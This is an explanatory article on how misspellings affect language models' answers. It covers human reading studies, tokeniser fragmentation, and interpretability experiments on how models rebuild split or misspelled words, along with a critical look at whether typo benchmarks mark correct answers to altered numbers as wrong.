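The best guess is that the baker made 84 rolls, so the best answer is 42. Even a reader who knows the typo rate and reasons perfectly will give that answer, and an experimenter who uses the original answer key will mark it wrong.

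Most quantities in a word problem are arbitrary, so a wrong number fits the context as well as the right one. Context sometimes helps, since readers can correct "42 hours in a day", and a 10 that has become 01 at least looks odd. Jurafsky and Martin note that advanced spelling correctors, such as one from Google in 2009, have a rule against changing numbers.

Ordinary words are much easier to recover, even when a typo produces another real word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, searched the British National Corpus for words that become identical if the order of their inner letters is ignored, such as "form" and "from". Only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words had such a twin, but some of these are common, so together they make up about 2.5% of the corpus's roughly 100 million words. The researchers hid each of these words and asked BERT, a language model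 from 2018, which of the twins fitted the sentence. It chose correctly in 96.6% of about 2.6 million sentences. Frequency alone may account for some of this, since "from" is far more common than "form", and the rest of each sentence had no typos. Still, context usually identifies a word even when the order of its inner letters is lost.

### What misspelled text costs people

In 2003 a chain email claimed that people can read jumbled words easily as long as the first and last letters stay in place. *The 'Cambridge email'*, by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, explains why that email was easy to read. Its short words were intact, its swapped letters were mostly neighbours, none of its jumbled words spelled another word, and the text was predictable. "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery" also keeps the first and last letters in place but is much harder to read.

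*Reading through a noisy channel* (Norris and Kinoshita, 2012) explains human word recognition as the same kind of inference. In their model, early vision gives uncertain evidence about which letters are present and in what order, and the reader has to recover the word from that evidence.

Working out misspelled words takes readers time. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) had 30 students read sentences in which about 40% of the words contained two swapped letters. Reading speed was 255 words a minute for normal text, 227 with swaps inside the words, 189 with swaps at the end and 163 with swaps at the beginning. The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, although half said there were a few words they had not understood.

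Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, also found that 20 younger and 20 older adults read jumbled sentences more slowly but understood them well. The researchers swapped letters in every word of five letters or more. Participants answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly and did no worse on jumbled sentences than on normal ones. When asked afterwards to circle any word they could not understand, 31 of the 40 circled none of the jumbled words.

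People can slow down or reread when a word is unclear. A standard language model uses the same amount of computation on every token, so it cannot do this unless it writes out its reasoning. However, these experiments do not show that people would solve mistyped word problems without errors, because the sentences had at most 15 words, no swap produced a real word, and the questions required no arithmetic.

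People find words with replaced letters harder to read than words with swapped letters. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which replacing inner letters with dissimilar ones ("prkylem" for "problem") tripled reading time and reduced comprehension. The formula explains this difference, because a swap keeps every letter of the word, so few other words fit, while a replacement removes some of the letters that identify it.

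People seem to keep closer track of the order of digits than of letters. Massol, Duñabeitia and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for Letter-Specific Position Coding Mechanisms*, asked people whether two strings of six characters were the same. Swapped characters were harder to notice than replaced ones, and this difference was larger for letters than for digits. This makes sense because 48 and 84 are both numbers, whereas "porblem" is likely to mean only "problem".

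### Typos in influential words

In an early experiment with language models, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020, *Adv-BERT*) varied which word received a typo. They used BERT to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and calculated how strongly the model's error on each sentence depended on each word. They then put one typo in the most influential word, the least influential word or a random word.

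Accuracy on clean text was 92.9%. It fell to 69.0% with a typo in the most influential word, 86.1% with one in a random word and 91.7% with one in the least influential word. These results are closer to worst cases than to the effect of ordinary mistakes, because the program tried several typos and kept those that misled the model. With ten typos in random words, accuracy fell to 39.3%, which is worse than guessing.

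Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds to spot typos in each of 100 sentences. With five typos per sentence, people noticed errors in an average of 41.3 sentences when the typos were in the least influential words, but only 18.8 when they were in the most influential. People easily notice a typo in a very common word, such as "ut's" for "it's", but it did not change the model's judgement.

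The location of a typo matters, but all three explanations predict that. When "inspire" became "inspird", the tokeniser split it into "ins", "pi" and "rd", so the model may have failed to recognise the word. It may also have relied on "inspire" as a cue for a positive review. Lost information is the least likely cause here, since a person can easily read "inspird".

The effect of a typo also depends on the task. One typo in a random word of a question about a passage lowered BERT's rate of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 35.6%, a far larger drop than for film reviews. The effect also varied by task in the newer models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

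### Fragmentation at equal length

Zhu and colleagues ran several controls on newer models to test whether fragmentation itself harms performance. In the first, their length experiment, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% on GSM8K questions padded with neutral words and 64.2% on equally long questions with keyboard noise. They attribute the difference to fragmentation.

The difference amounts to 10 questions out of 500. The standard error of a single score near 65% is

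√(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. Both conditions used the same questions, which may make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the paper does not report how many answers changed in each direction. Letter swaps, which fragmented the text equally, also point the other way, since the model scored 2 points higher with them than with padding. This experiment gives no good reason to think that fragmentation does harm beyond its effect on length.

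Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that swaps do not fit the pattern, and rely instead on a logistic regression of 4,160 cases. This method estimates how the odds of failure change with a given measurement. Each increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93. For example, if the risk were 20% at average fragmentation, it would be about 33% one standard deviation above average. The increase in token count was a much weaker predictor, with a factor of 1.29.

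But the cases combine typo rates from 5% to 30%, so fragmentation may predict failure only because text with more typos is more fragmented, and some of those typos damage numbers.

When Zhu and colleagues included both fragmentation and token count in the regression, the factor for fragmentation rose to 2.84 and the one for token count fell to 0.61. They take this as evidence that length is not the cause, which is probably right. But a factor below 1 means that, at equal fragmentation, prompts that grew by more tokens failed less often, and extra tokens are unlikely to protect a model. The mix of tasks may explain the low factor. BoolQ questions come with a whole passage, so typos add many tokens to them, and models lost the least accuracy on BoolQ as typos increased. The same mix could affect the estimate for fragmentation.

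### Sound-alike words and scanning errors

A better test varies the kind of damage to separate the effect of fragmentation from other effects. Zhu and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 questions per task. Besides the usual typos, they used words that sound alike, which a speech recogniser might confuse, and characters that look alike, which a scanner might confuse. Fragmentation in this table is the number of new tokens divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt.

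| Damage | Fragmentation, BoolQ | Accuracy, BoolQ | Fragmentation, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88 | 0 | 95 |
| Sound-alikes, 10% | 0 | 91 | 0 | 93 |
| Sound-alikes, 20% | 0 | 89 | 0 | 94 |
| Keyboard noise, 10% | 0.049 | 89 | 0.035 | 90 |
| Letter swaps, 10% | 0.062 | 89 | 0.048 | 79 |
| Scanning errors, 10% | 0.086 | 89 | 0.061 | 91 |
| Scanning errors, 20% | 0.181 | 91 | 0.154 | 93 |

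Scanning errors at the higher rate fragmented GSM8K questions three times as much as letter swaps did, yet the model scored 14 points higher on them. With 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but this one is large enough to take seriously. The amount of fragmentation clearly does not determine the harm, at least in a large model. (The one-billion-parameter models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained lost about as much accuracy to scanning errors as to other English noise.)

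Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation is necessary but not sufficient for harm. On their account, scanning errors produce pieces the model has often seen, while letter swaps produce unfamiliar ones. But they did not measure how familiar the pieces were, and the BoolQ results fit this explanation poorly. Letter swaps fragmented the BoolQ prompts more than the GSM8K ones, presumably into pieces just as unfamiliar, yet accuracy on BoolQ did not fall.

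Unlike BoolQ answers, GSM8K answers depend on exact numbers. A large model can usually still read a word whose letters have been swapped, but swapping the digits of a number produces a different number. This would explain why letter swaps reduced accuracy on only one of the two tasks, without any assumption about familiar fragments.

### Damaged numbers and the answer key

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of numbers using 237 GSM8K answers that four models had got right on clean text. After letter swaps in 10% of the words, the answers became wrong in 77% of cases where a swap had hit a number, compared with 33% of cases where none had.

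They then put three measurements into one regression: whether a number was damaged, what fraction of the tokens was damaged, and how much attention the damaged tokens received. Only the first reliably predicted failure. The fraction of damaged tokens had an odds factor of 1.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 3.45, so the sample was too small to rule out a large effect. Still, unlike in the earlier regression, the amount of damage was not a clear predictor once the typo rate was fixed and damaged numbers had their own variable.

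Zhu and colleagues explain the result by saying that a quantity usually appears once and nothing else in the problem can replace it. That is correct, but it also means that swapping a number's digits creates a different problem with a different answer. If a typo changes 48 rolls to 84 and a model answers 42, the model has read and reasoned correctly but is marked wrong because the answer key is for 48 rolls. Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as preserving the meaning of the prompt, which is untrue in these cases, and they report no check of whether the "wrong" answers were right for the altered numbers.

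A simple way to check this would be to work out the new answer to every problem with a changed number and mark the model's reply against it. If most of the 77% were correct answers to the altered problems, they would not be model failures. The other 23% presumably survived because the damaged number was irrelevant or because the damage was visible, as when 10 becomes 01.

Damaged numbers also show that fragmentation isn't necessary for harm. Damage to numbers is the best predictor of failure in Zhu and colleagues' data, yet they describe a damaged number as still valid and too short to fragment.

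How much this inflates the scores depends on how often the typo program changes numbers. Letter swaps certainly change some, since the regression counts them. The paper does not state whether keyboard noise does too, and its results conflict. A wrong key could turn 5 into 6, while a swap cannot change a one-digit number, so if keyboard noise affected digits, it should damage at least as many numbers as swaps do. Yet all four models in the main comparison lost less accuracy on GSM8K to keyboard noise than to swaps, which suggests that keyboard noise leaves digits alone. However, keyboard noise in 30% of the words lowered the GSM8K score of Qwen3.5-9B by 65 points. Hu and colleagues, who protected numbers, measured losses of at most 40 points in other models with a typo in every word, so the 65-point loss is hard to explain if the numbers were intact.

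The results for GPT-5.4 also suggest that swapped digits are a special case. The table shows how many more questions out of 100 the model got wrong when 10% of the words had typos.

| Test | Keyboard noise, reasoning off | Letter swaps, reasoning off | Keyboard noise, reasoning on | Letter swaps, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | −3 | 23 | 8 |
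| GSM8K | 4 | 15 | 9 | 23 |

Human readers find swapped letters easier than wrong ones, and GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern on the three tests that rarely depend on exact numbers. The pattern reverses on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic. If swapped letters were generally harder for the model, they would have been harder on all four tests, so the losses on GSM8K probably come largely from numbers that changed.

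### Damage to relevant and irrelevant sentences

If broken tokens did harm just by being in the prompt, for example by drawing attention away from other words, their location should not matter much. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GSM-IC, a version of GSM8K that adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem. In the pencil problem, this might be a sentence about the age of Maria's cousin. They swapped letters either in the text needed to solve the problem or in an irrelevant passage of equal length.

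Damaging the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 28.0), while damaging the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2, which includes zero). The damaged tokens drew extra attention in both cases. This test is the best designed of the controls because each problem serves as its own comparison and the experimenters chose which part to damage.

The result counts against the idea that fragments are harmful wherever they occur, but it does not show why damage to relevant text is harmful. The relevant text contains the quantities, and Zhu and colleagues do not mention protecting them, so an unknown part of the 21 points again comes from problems that were altered without updating the answer key. The rest could come from words that the model failed to recognise or from missing cues for a shortcut. A third version of each problem, with typos in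 the relevant words but none in the numbers, would have shown how much of the effect remains when the answer has not changed.

### Failures with intact numbers

The closest thing to that third version is the group of answers in which no number was hit, of which 33% turned wrong. These failures could make up a large part of the total. If 30 out of 100 solved problems had a damaged number, for instance, about 23 failures would come from those 30 and another 23 from the remaining 70. (The paper does not give the real proportion.)

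Probably few of these problems became unanswerable. Swapping letters sometimes produces another word, as when "from" becomes "form", but context usually shows which word was meant. It is unclear whether a typo in a word such as "twelve" or "half" counted as damage to a number. A misspelled "half" is usually still readable, so if a model fails on it, the cause is not lost information in the strict sense.

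However, 33% probably exaggerates the effect of misspelling. The figure counts correct answers that became wrong but not wrong answers that became correct. Small models can barely solve some problems, and almost any change to the text can make those answers right or wrong. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) measured this without typos, by testing three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 677 GSM8K problems and changing either the names or the way the numbers were written, but not their values. Between 28.8% and 45.1% of the answers changed, and rewriting the numbers did more damage than replacing the names. The two studies used different models and may count changes differently, but correctly spelled variants evidently change answers about as often as typos that leave the numbers intact.

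Net losses are much smaller. When Liu and colleagues put typos in 10% of the words in GSM8K problems but left the numbers intact, the four models they tested lost between 1.3 and 2.7 points. We can't tell how much of the 33% is due to misspelling without knowing how many answers to the same problems turn wrong after a harmless change, such as an added "um". Zhu and colleagues report only that overall accuracy barely changed when fillers were added, and answers that turned wrong could have been offset by others that turned right.

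## Experiments inside the network: how misspelled words are rebuilt and what blocks it

With open models, researchers can check more directly whether a model recognised a misspelled word. They can read the hidden states (the numbers that represent each position in each layer) or change them and see whether the answer changes.

When a model receives "left" as the separate tokens l, e, f and t, it has to connect them with a word it normally receives as one token. It can only have learned that connection in training.

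### How a model learns which letters a token contains

Language models can spell many tokens correctly even though their input doesn't show the individual letters. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models of about 7 billion parameters each three worked examples, such as "hello" followed by its letters, then asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. Llama-3-8B spelled 94.4% of 19,724 tokens without an error, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% of its own set correctly. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time but were less accurate on later letters.

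To find where the models store this knowledge, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a particular letter from a token's embedding. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probes got the first letter right more than 80% of the time, but accuracy fell with each later position. The embeddings therefore hold little of a word's spelling beyond its start, at least in a form these probes could detect.

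The researchers then trained probes on hidden states recorded at each layer while the models were spelling. Probe accuracy rose sharply partway through the network, a little under halfway in Llama-3-8B. Probes on late layers were partly detecting the letter the model was about to write. Still, the rise suggests that models compute most of a spelling in their layers rather than simply looking it up in the embedding.

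A model that spells well will not necessarily read misspellings well, because reading a typo means working from letters to an unknown word, the reverse of spelling.

Spelling is hard to learn from ordinary text because people rarely mention which letters a word contains. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) studied how long models take to learn it. They trained models with 10 million parameters on 19 artificial tasks, 12 of which involved letters, such as deleting every r from a sentence or restoring words written backwards. In the main experiments the sentences were strings of random words, so the models could not rely on grammar or meaning.

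Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or its words were longer. The number of training steps before the rise was roughly proportional to

√(V × K),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K is the number of letters in each. With K fixed, raising V from 8,192 to 32,768 doubles the wait, because V is four times as large and √4 = 2.

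The scoring may exaggerate the suddenness, since an output with one wrong letter counted as a complete failure. The delay itself seems to occur because models can't directly see the letters in a token. When Cosma and colleagues added a small module that gave each token access to its letters, the models learned the tasks early at every vocabulary size. Without the module, models trained on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 never learned them, although large models, which train on far more text, do learn to spell. The slow learning also fits Jain and colleagues' finding that OLMo-2-7B gradually became better at recognising resplit text during pretraining.

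### Finding the rebuilt word

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* looked for whole words inside models that had received every word as single letters. The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each layer, they took these steps:

1. Multiply the hidden state at each letter by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score.
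2. Keep the five tokens with the highest scores at each letter.
3. Pool these tokens over the whole question.
4. Count how many of the question's normal tokens are in the pool.

If T is the set of different tokens in the canonical tokenisation and P is the pool for a layer, the recovery score for that layer is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|.

For example, if a question has 20 different tokens and 15 of them appear in the pool, the score is 15/20, or 75%. These are the results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that usually have four options:

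| Model | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, single letters | Loss in points | Highest recovery score in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 35.8 | 69.9% |

All three models rebuilt more than half of the tokens, but the recovery score does not predict robustness across model families. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more tokens than Qwen2.5-7B but lost about 16 times as many accuracy points. An early version of Mistral-7B had a similar recovery pattern to Qwen2.5-7B, yet its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, which is chance level.

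Within a family, the models that recovered more words in their early layers also lost less accuracy. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 24.5 points, the 3B version lost 6.7 and the 7B version lost 2.3. But larger models are better at most things, so this correlation does not show that better recovery caused the smaller losses.

The score can also miss words that a model has understood. Qwen2.5-7B's highest score was 86% for two-letter tokens but 39% for tokens of five or more letters, which include most of the words that matter in a science question. The model answered 93% of the questions, which it could hardly have done without understanding many of those words, so it probably represents them in a form that the embedding table does not reveal.

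Pooling could inflate the score, because a token counts even if it appears at the letters of a different word. When the researchers counted only tokens found at the word's own letters, the scores fell slightly but the pattern stayed the same.

### Removing the word and separating its letters

A rebuilt word might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers removed it from the hidden states. Each token has a direction w in the output embedding table, which the model uses to turn its final hidden states into words. At each letter of the word, they replaced the hidden state h with

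h − ⟨h, w⟩w,

where ⟨h, w⟩ is the dot product of h and w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), for instance, the dot product is 3 and the new hidden state is (0, 4). The part that pointed along w is gone and the rest is unchanged.

The researchers applied this from a chosen layer to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers and changed little when they started late. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, but removing them greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the others became recoverable later, when removing them made little difference. Llama's high recovery score did not protect it, perhaps because many of its words appeared too late to be useful.

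Starting the removal at an earlier layer also changes more layers, because the removal continues to the last one. The study doesn't report a comparison with removing an unrelated direction, so part of the drop could be an effect of removing any direction.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split the names of countries into two tokens and asked Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly. They then deleted some of the outputs of its feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that transforms every position separately after attention has moved information between positions. Deleting the outputs that carried the country's name, in about 5% of the layers, lowered accuracy to 41%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it only to 74%. The model evidently used the rebuilt name to find the capital.

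The 2026 word-recovery study also tested how models combine letters into words by blocking attention between letters of the same word. The researchers set the attention scores between those letters to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. Blocking this attention from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking it only in later layers had a much smaller effect. Blocking it in just the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores in all three models.

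In one example, the question "What is the capital of France?" was split into single letters. The model normally gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. With attention blocked only among the letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" fell to 18%, with "Rome" at 17%, "Berlin" at 12% and "Madrid" at 7%. The model still treated the question as one about a capital city but had largely lost the information about which country, so it could reason well and still give a wrong answer.

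### Why some pieces merge and others do not

A typo usually splits a word into pieces larger than single letters, and some combinations of pieces are harder to merge than others. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this in Llama-2-7B with 8,933 words that are normally one token. They split each word in two and compared the second piece's hidden state near the end of the network with the hidden state for the whole word. Greater similarity meant the model had rebuilt the word better. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the whole word in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, and in 24% among the lowest fifth.

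The position of a split can affect a model's predictions more than how much of the word stays whole. When the researchers split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions for the next token hardly changed, but when they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the d were the start of "draft" or "diet". The extra r in "leftr" could have the same effect, even though "left" is intact.

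To find out which parts of the network merge the pieces, Busigin and Pinter paired a split that worked with one that failed. They copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and measured how much of the gap between the two runs this closed.

| Pieces in the pair | Splits that worked and failed | Gap closed by copying attention | Gap closed by copying the feed-forward network |
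|---|---|---|---|
| Same second piece | "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | 53% | At most 28% |
| Same first piece | "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | 1% | 53% |

Both 53% figures come from the second layer. In that layer, attention carries information about the first piece to the position of the second, and the feed-forward network combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found these two steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild. In Llama-2-7B, copying the full hidden state closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six.

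They could also predict from an early layer whether a merge would work. Given one of the most successful splits and one of the least successful, their measure ranked the two correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in sentences. They did not test it on typos. If it works on typos too, researchers could check whether wrong answers to mistyped problems tend to follow failed merges.

### From split words to misspelled words

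All these experiments used words that were split but correctly spelled, so the results cover only part of what a model must do to handle a typo.

Kaplan and colleagues compared how Llama-2-7B processes split words and misspelled words. They took single-token words from Wikipedia text and either split them into two to five tokens or misspelled them by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. They also gave the model the 100 tokens before each word. They then checked whether the hidden state at the word's last token was closer to the original word's embedding than to any other token's.

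| Damage to the word | Recovered in the best single layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Split, correctly spelled | more than 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelled | about 40% | 66% |

Recovery was thus about half as high for misspelled words as for words that were only split. This agrees with the English accuracy results, where misspelling every word lowered accuracy at least about twice as much as splitting every word into letters. The recovery comparison is rough because the researchers do not report matching the number of pieces. Newer models may also recover more. It remains unclear whether the misspelled words were harder to recover because their letters were wrong or because typos produce pieces that are harder to merge.

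More severe misspellings are harder to recover. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the scrambled word's last piece and that of the original word. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the similarity was close to 1 by the final layer. With all of them scrambled, it reached only about 0.5.

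Replacing all the surrounding words with underscores made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that models depend mainly on the form of a word, while people rely more on context when the form is unclear. However, every test word had at least ten letters, and few other words resemble a scrambled "relationship", so the models had little need for context. The result may not apply to a short, ambiguous typo such as "losr".

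### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

If models had a separate mechanism for correcting typos, switching it off should make them worse at handling mistyped text but not clean text. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for such a mechanism in ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word in each.

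They also made a control version that was correctly spelled but had the same number of tokens. If a typo turned "young" into "youneg", which the tokeniser splits into "you" and "neg", the control version split "young" into "y" and "oung". For each neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward network), they calculated

Δ = average activity on typos − the larger of its averages on clean text and on split text.

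A high Δ means the neuron responds to the misspelling itself and not just to the extra token. The researchers switched off the 0.5% of neurons with the highest Δ, which they called typo neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models.

| Model | Text | All neurons on | Typo neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | clean | 100 | 84 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | mistyped | 86 | 73 | 87 |
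| Gemma-2-9B | clean | 100 | 93 | 99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | mistyped | 93 | 90 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-27B | clean | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-27B | mistyped | 95 | 91 | 94 |

Switching off the typo neurons lowered scores at least as much on clean text as on mistyped text in all three models, so these neurons cannot be dedicated to correcting spelling. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish neurons that help to repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disturbed.

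The researchers also looked for typo heads among the attention heads, the units in each layer that calculate attention in parallel. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off the heads that responded most to typos did less harm than switching off random heads. But the comparison was very uneven. Switching off a random 1.5% of heads lowered the largest model's accuracy on clean text from 100% to 35%, probably because they included some vital ones.

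Llama-3.2-1B may have a more specialised head. One head in its first layer moves information between the pieces of a word. In a small informal test, the model could explain that "comptuer" means a computer, but not after the experimenter switched this head off. Switching it off had no noticeable effect on text without typos. The measurements used single words with their first two letters swapped, without helpful context, so other heads may matter more in full sentences. The head also seems to merge split words in general, which would make it part of the same process that rebuilds correctly spelled words.

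### How much attention fragments receive

All these studies test whether a model can rebuild a damaged word. Zhu and colleagues propose a further problem, attention diversion, in which fragments draw attention away from the words the model needs. They measured the share of all attention that went to damaged tokens. The table shows this share at a typo rate of 10%, next to the average loss of accuracy across their four tests.

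| Model | Attention share, keyboard noise | Loss in points | Attention share, letter swaps | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 14.6 | 10.1% | 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 11.2 | 12.2% | 12.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 12.4 | 18.6% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.1% | 13.7 | 30.7% | 16.7 |

A larger share of attention on damaged tokens evidently does not mean a larger loss of accuracy. Of the models compared, Llama gave damaged tokens the smallest share of its attention but lost the most accuracy to keyboard noise. Qwen gave them about three times as large a share and lost slightly less, though its share is not fully comparable because Qwen3.5-9B uses attention in only some of its layers. Llama also gave damaged tokens less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ but lost far more accuracy on GSM8K.

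It is also unclear how disproportionate these shares of attention are. In Zhu and colleagues' length experiment, keyboard noise created new tokens amounting to 8% of the clean prompt's length. By that measure, Llama's 7.7% is about what the fragments would receive if attention were spread evenly. In another of their measurements, averaged over four tokenisers and two tasks, the new tokens amounted to 3.9%, which would make Llama's share about twice what an even spread would give. Qwen's share is well above both figures.

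The problem in which Llama's answer changed from 14 to 4 is a misleading illustration. Damaged tokens received 67% of the attention in that example, almost nine times the model's average, but the example covers only four middle layers, where their share tends to be high.

### Changing embeddings and suppressing attention

Zhu and colleagues changed the damaged embeddings and the diverted attention one at a time to test whether either causes wrong answers, since correlations cannot show this. The first test used Llama-3.1-8B on 100 GSM8K problems with keyboard noise in 10% of the words. For each token in the noisy text that did not occur nearby in the clean text, they looked for a similar clean token within five positions and used its embedding instead. They replaced about three of the roughly 75 embeddings in each problem.

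Accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text, so the change recovered 10 of the 38 lost points. Zhu and colleagues give no confidence interval for this result. If the two scores came from separate sets of 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, though using the same questions for both may narrow it. The replacements came from the clean text, so part of the gain may come from restoring a number that a typo had changed.

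The second test reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attention to unusual tokens, using 200 examples. Accuracy fell, by as much as 31 points on GSM8K, whereas it should have risen if the fragments only distracted the model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model needs the fragments to reconstruct the words, which fits the evidence on word recovery.

The method is too blunt to establish this, however. It measures how far each token's hidden state is from the average, calls that distance s, and multiplies the attention to the token by

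1 / (1 + e^(λs)),

with λ set to 0.5 or 0.9. Even a token exactly at the average, where s is 0, has its attention multiplied by 1/2. With λ at 0.5, a token at a distance of 4 keeps only 12%. The change therefore affects correctly spelled words and numbers as well as fragments, and any of these that happen to be far from the average lose most of their attention. Applying the same suppression to clean problems would show how much of the 31-point fall has nothing to do with typos.

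### Restoring attention and content together

Zhu and colleagues' most ambitious experiment restored the two separately and together. They gave four models 100 GSM8K problems each, with letter swaps in 10% of the words, and matched the positions in each damaged prompt to positions in the clean one. They then ran the damaged prompt in three altered versions:

- with the attention scores from the clean run
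- with the embeddings of the clean tokens
- with both

They report how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered:

recovery = (accuracy after the change − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy).

In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, typos led to 34 fewer correct answers out of 100. Restoring both attention and embeddings brought back 24 of those 34, so the recovery was 71%. A negative figure means the change lowered accuracy further. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

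| Model | Answers lost to typos | Attention restored | Embeddings restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% (−88 to −8) | 56% (24 to 88) | 71% (41 to 103) |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% (−87 to 10) | 25% (−8 to 56) | 54% (17 to 94) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% (−164 to −3) | −27% (−100 to 15) | 45% (9 to 79) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% (−625 to −64) | 21% (−100 to 83) | −50% (−300 to 18) |

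Combining attention scores from the clean text with embeddings from the misspelled text made performance worse in all four models, and the interval for the effect excludes zero in three. Diverted attention therefore cannot be fixed separately while the misspelled tokens stay in place. This is the experiment's most secure result, but the clean scores came from different hidden states, and imposing any mismatched attention pattern might harm a model's performance.

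Zhu and colleagues also conclude that restoring only the embeddings is insufficient and that the two repairs together recover much more than the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect exceeds that sum in all four models, and every interval for the difference excludes zero. The evidence that embeddings alone are insufficient is weaker. In Llama, restoring only the embeddings recovered 56% of the loss, and the interval overlaps heavily with the one for both repairs. In the other three models, the intervals for embeddings alone include zero, so the test cannot distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

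The success of the combined repair is also less informative than it looks, because clean embeddings and clean attention together nearly restore the clean prompt. The incomplete recovery and Qwen's negative point estimate are the surprising results.

The shortfall probably comes from how the researchers matched the two prompts. The restored prompt keeps the length of the damaged one, so if a typo has split "left" into three fragments, the embedding of "left" goes into all three positions. The clean attention scores include a correction that divides the attention among these copies. Restoring attention may therefore help partly by repairing a flaw that restoring the embeddings introduced, which would make the two repairs look more dependent on each other than they are.

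Changed numbers could produce much of the same pattern even if fragmentation had no effect. Suppose a letter swap has turned 15 pencils into 51. Restoring clean attention directs the model to the right place, but the number there is still wrong. Zhu and colleagues make this point themselves to explain why attention alone does not help. Restoring the embedding of 15 brings back the original problem, and adding clean attention brings the model even closer to the clean run. Their letter swaps did change some numbers, so the experiment cannot show whether the model failed to rebuild a misspelled word or correctly read a different problem.

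## Tests for reliance on surface patterns instead of reasoning

A model can recover every misspelled word and still rely on a shortcut, such as subtracting whenever "gave" and "left" appear. Experiments on word recovery cannot detect such shortcuts because they only measure whether the model recovered the right word.

The argument for using typos to test for such shortcuts is that a model that fails on a misspelled problem never understood the original. Someone who understands the pencil problem will get 7 whatever the girl's name is, even if two letters in "left" are swapped. Language models' answers do change with details like these, often in a direction that researchers can predict, so the errors are not just random. Popular test questions and their solutions are also all over the internet, so a model can score well by remembering an answer or imitating the solution to a similar problem.

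That conclusion doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks the skill the problem requires and one that has the skill but fails to use it on odd-looking text. The correctly spelled version in which Maria's brother gives her the five pencils can separate the two cases. A model that uses the shortcut will still answer 7, while a model with the skill will answer 17, even if it fails on "lfet".

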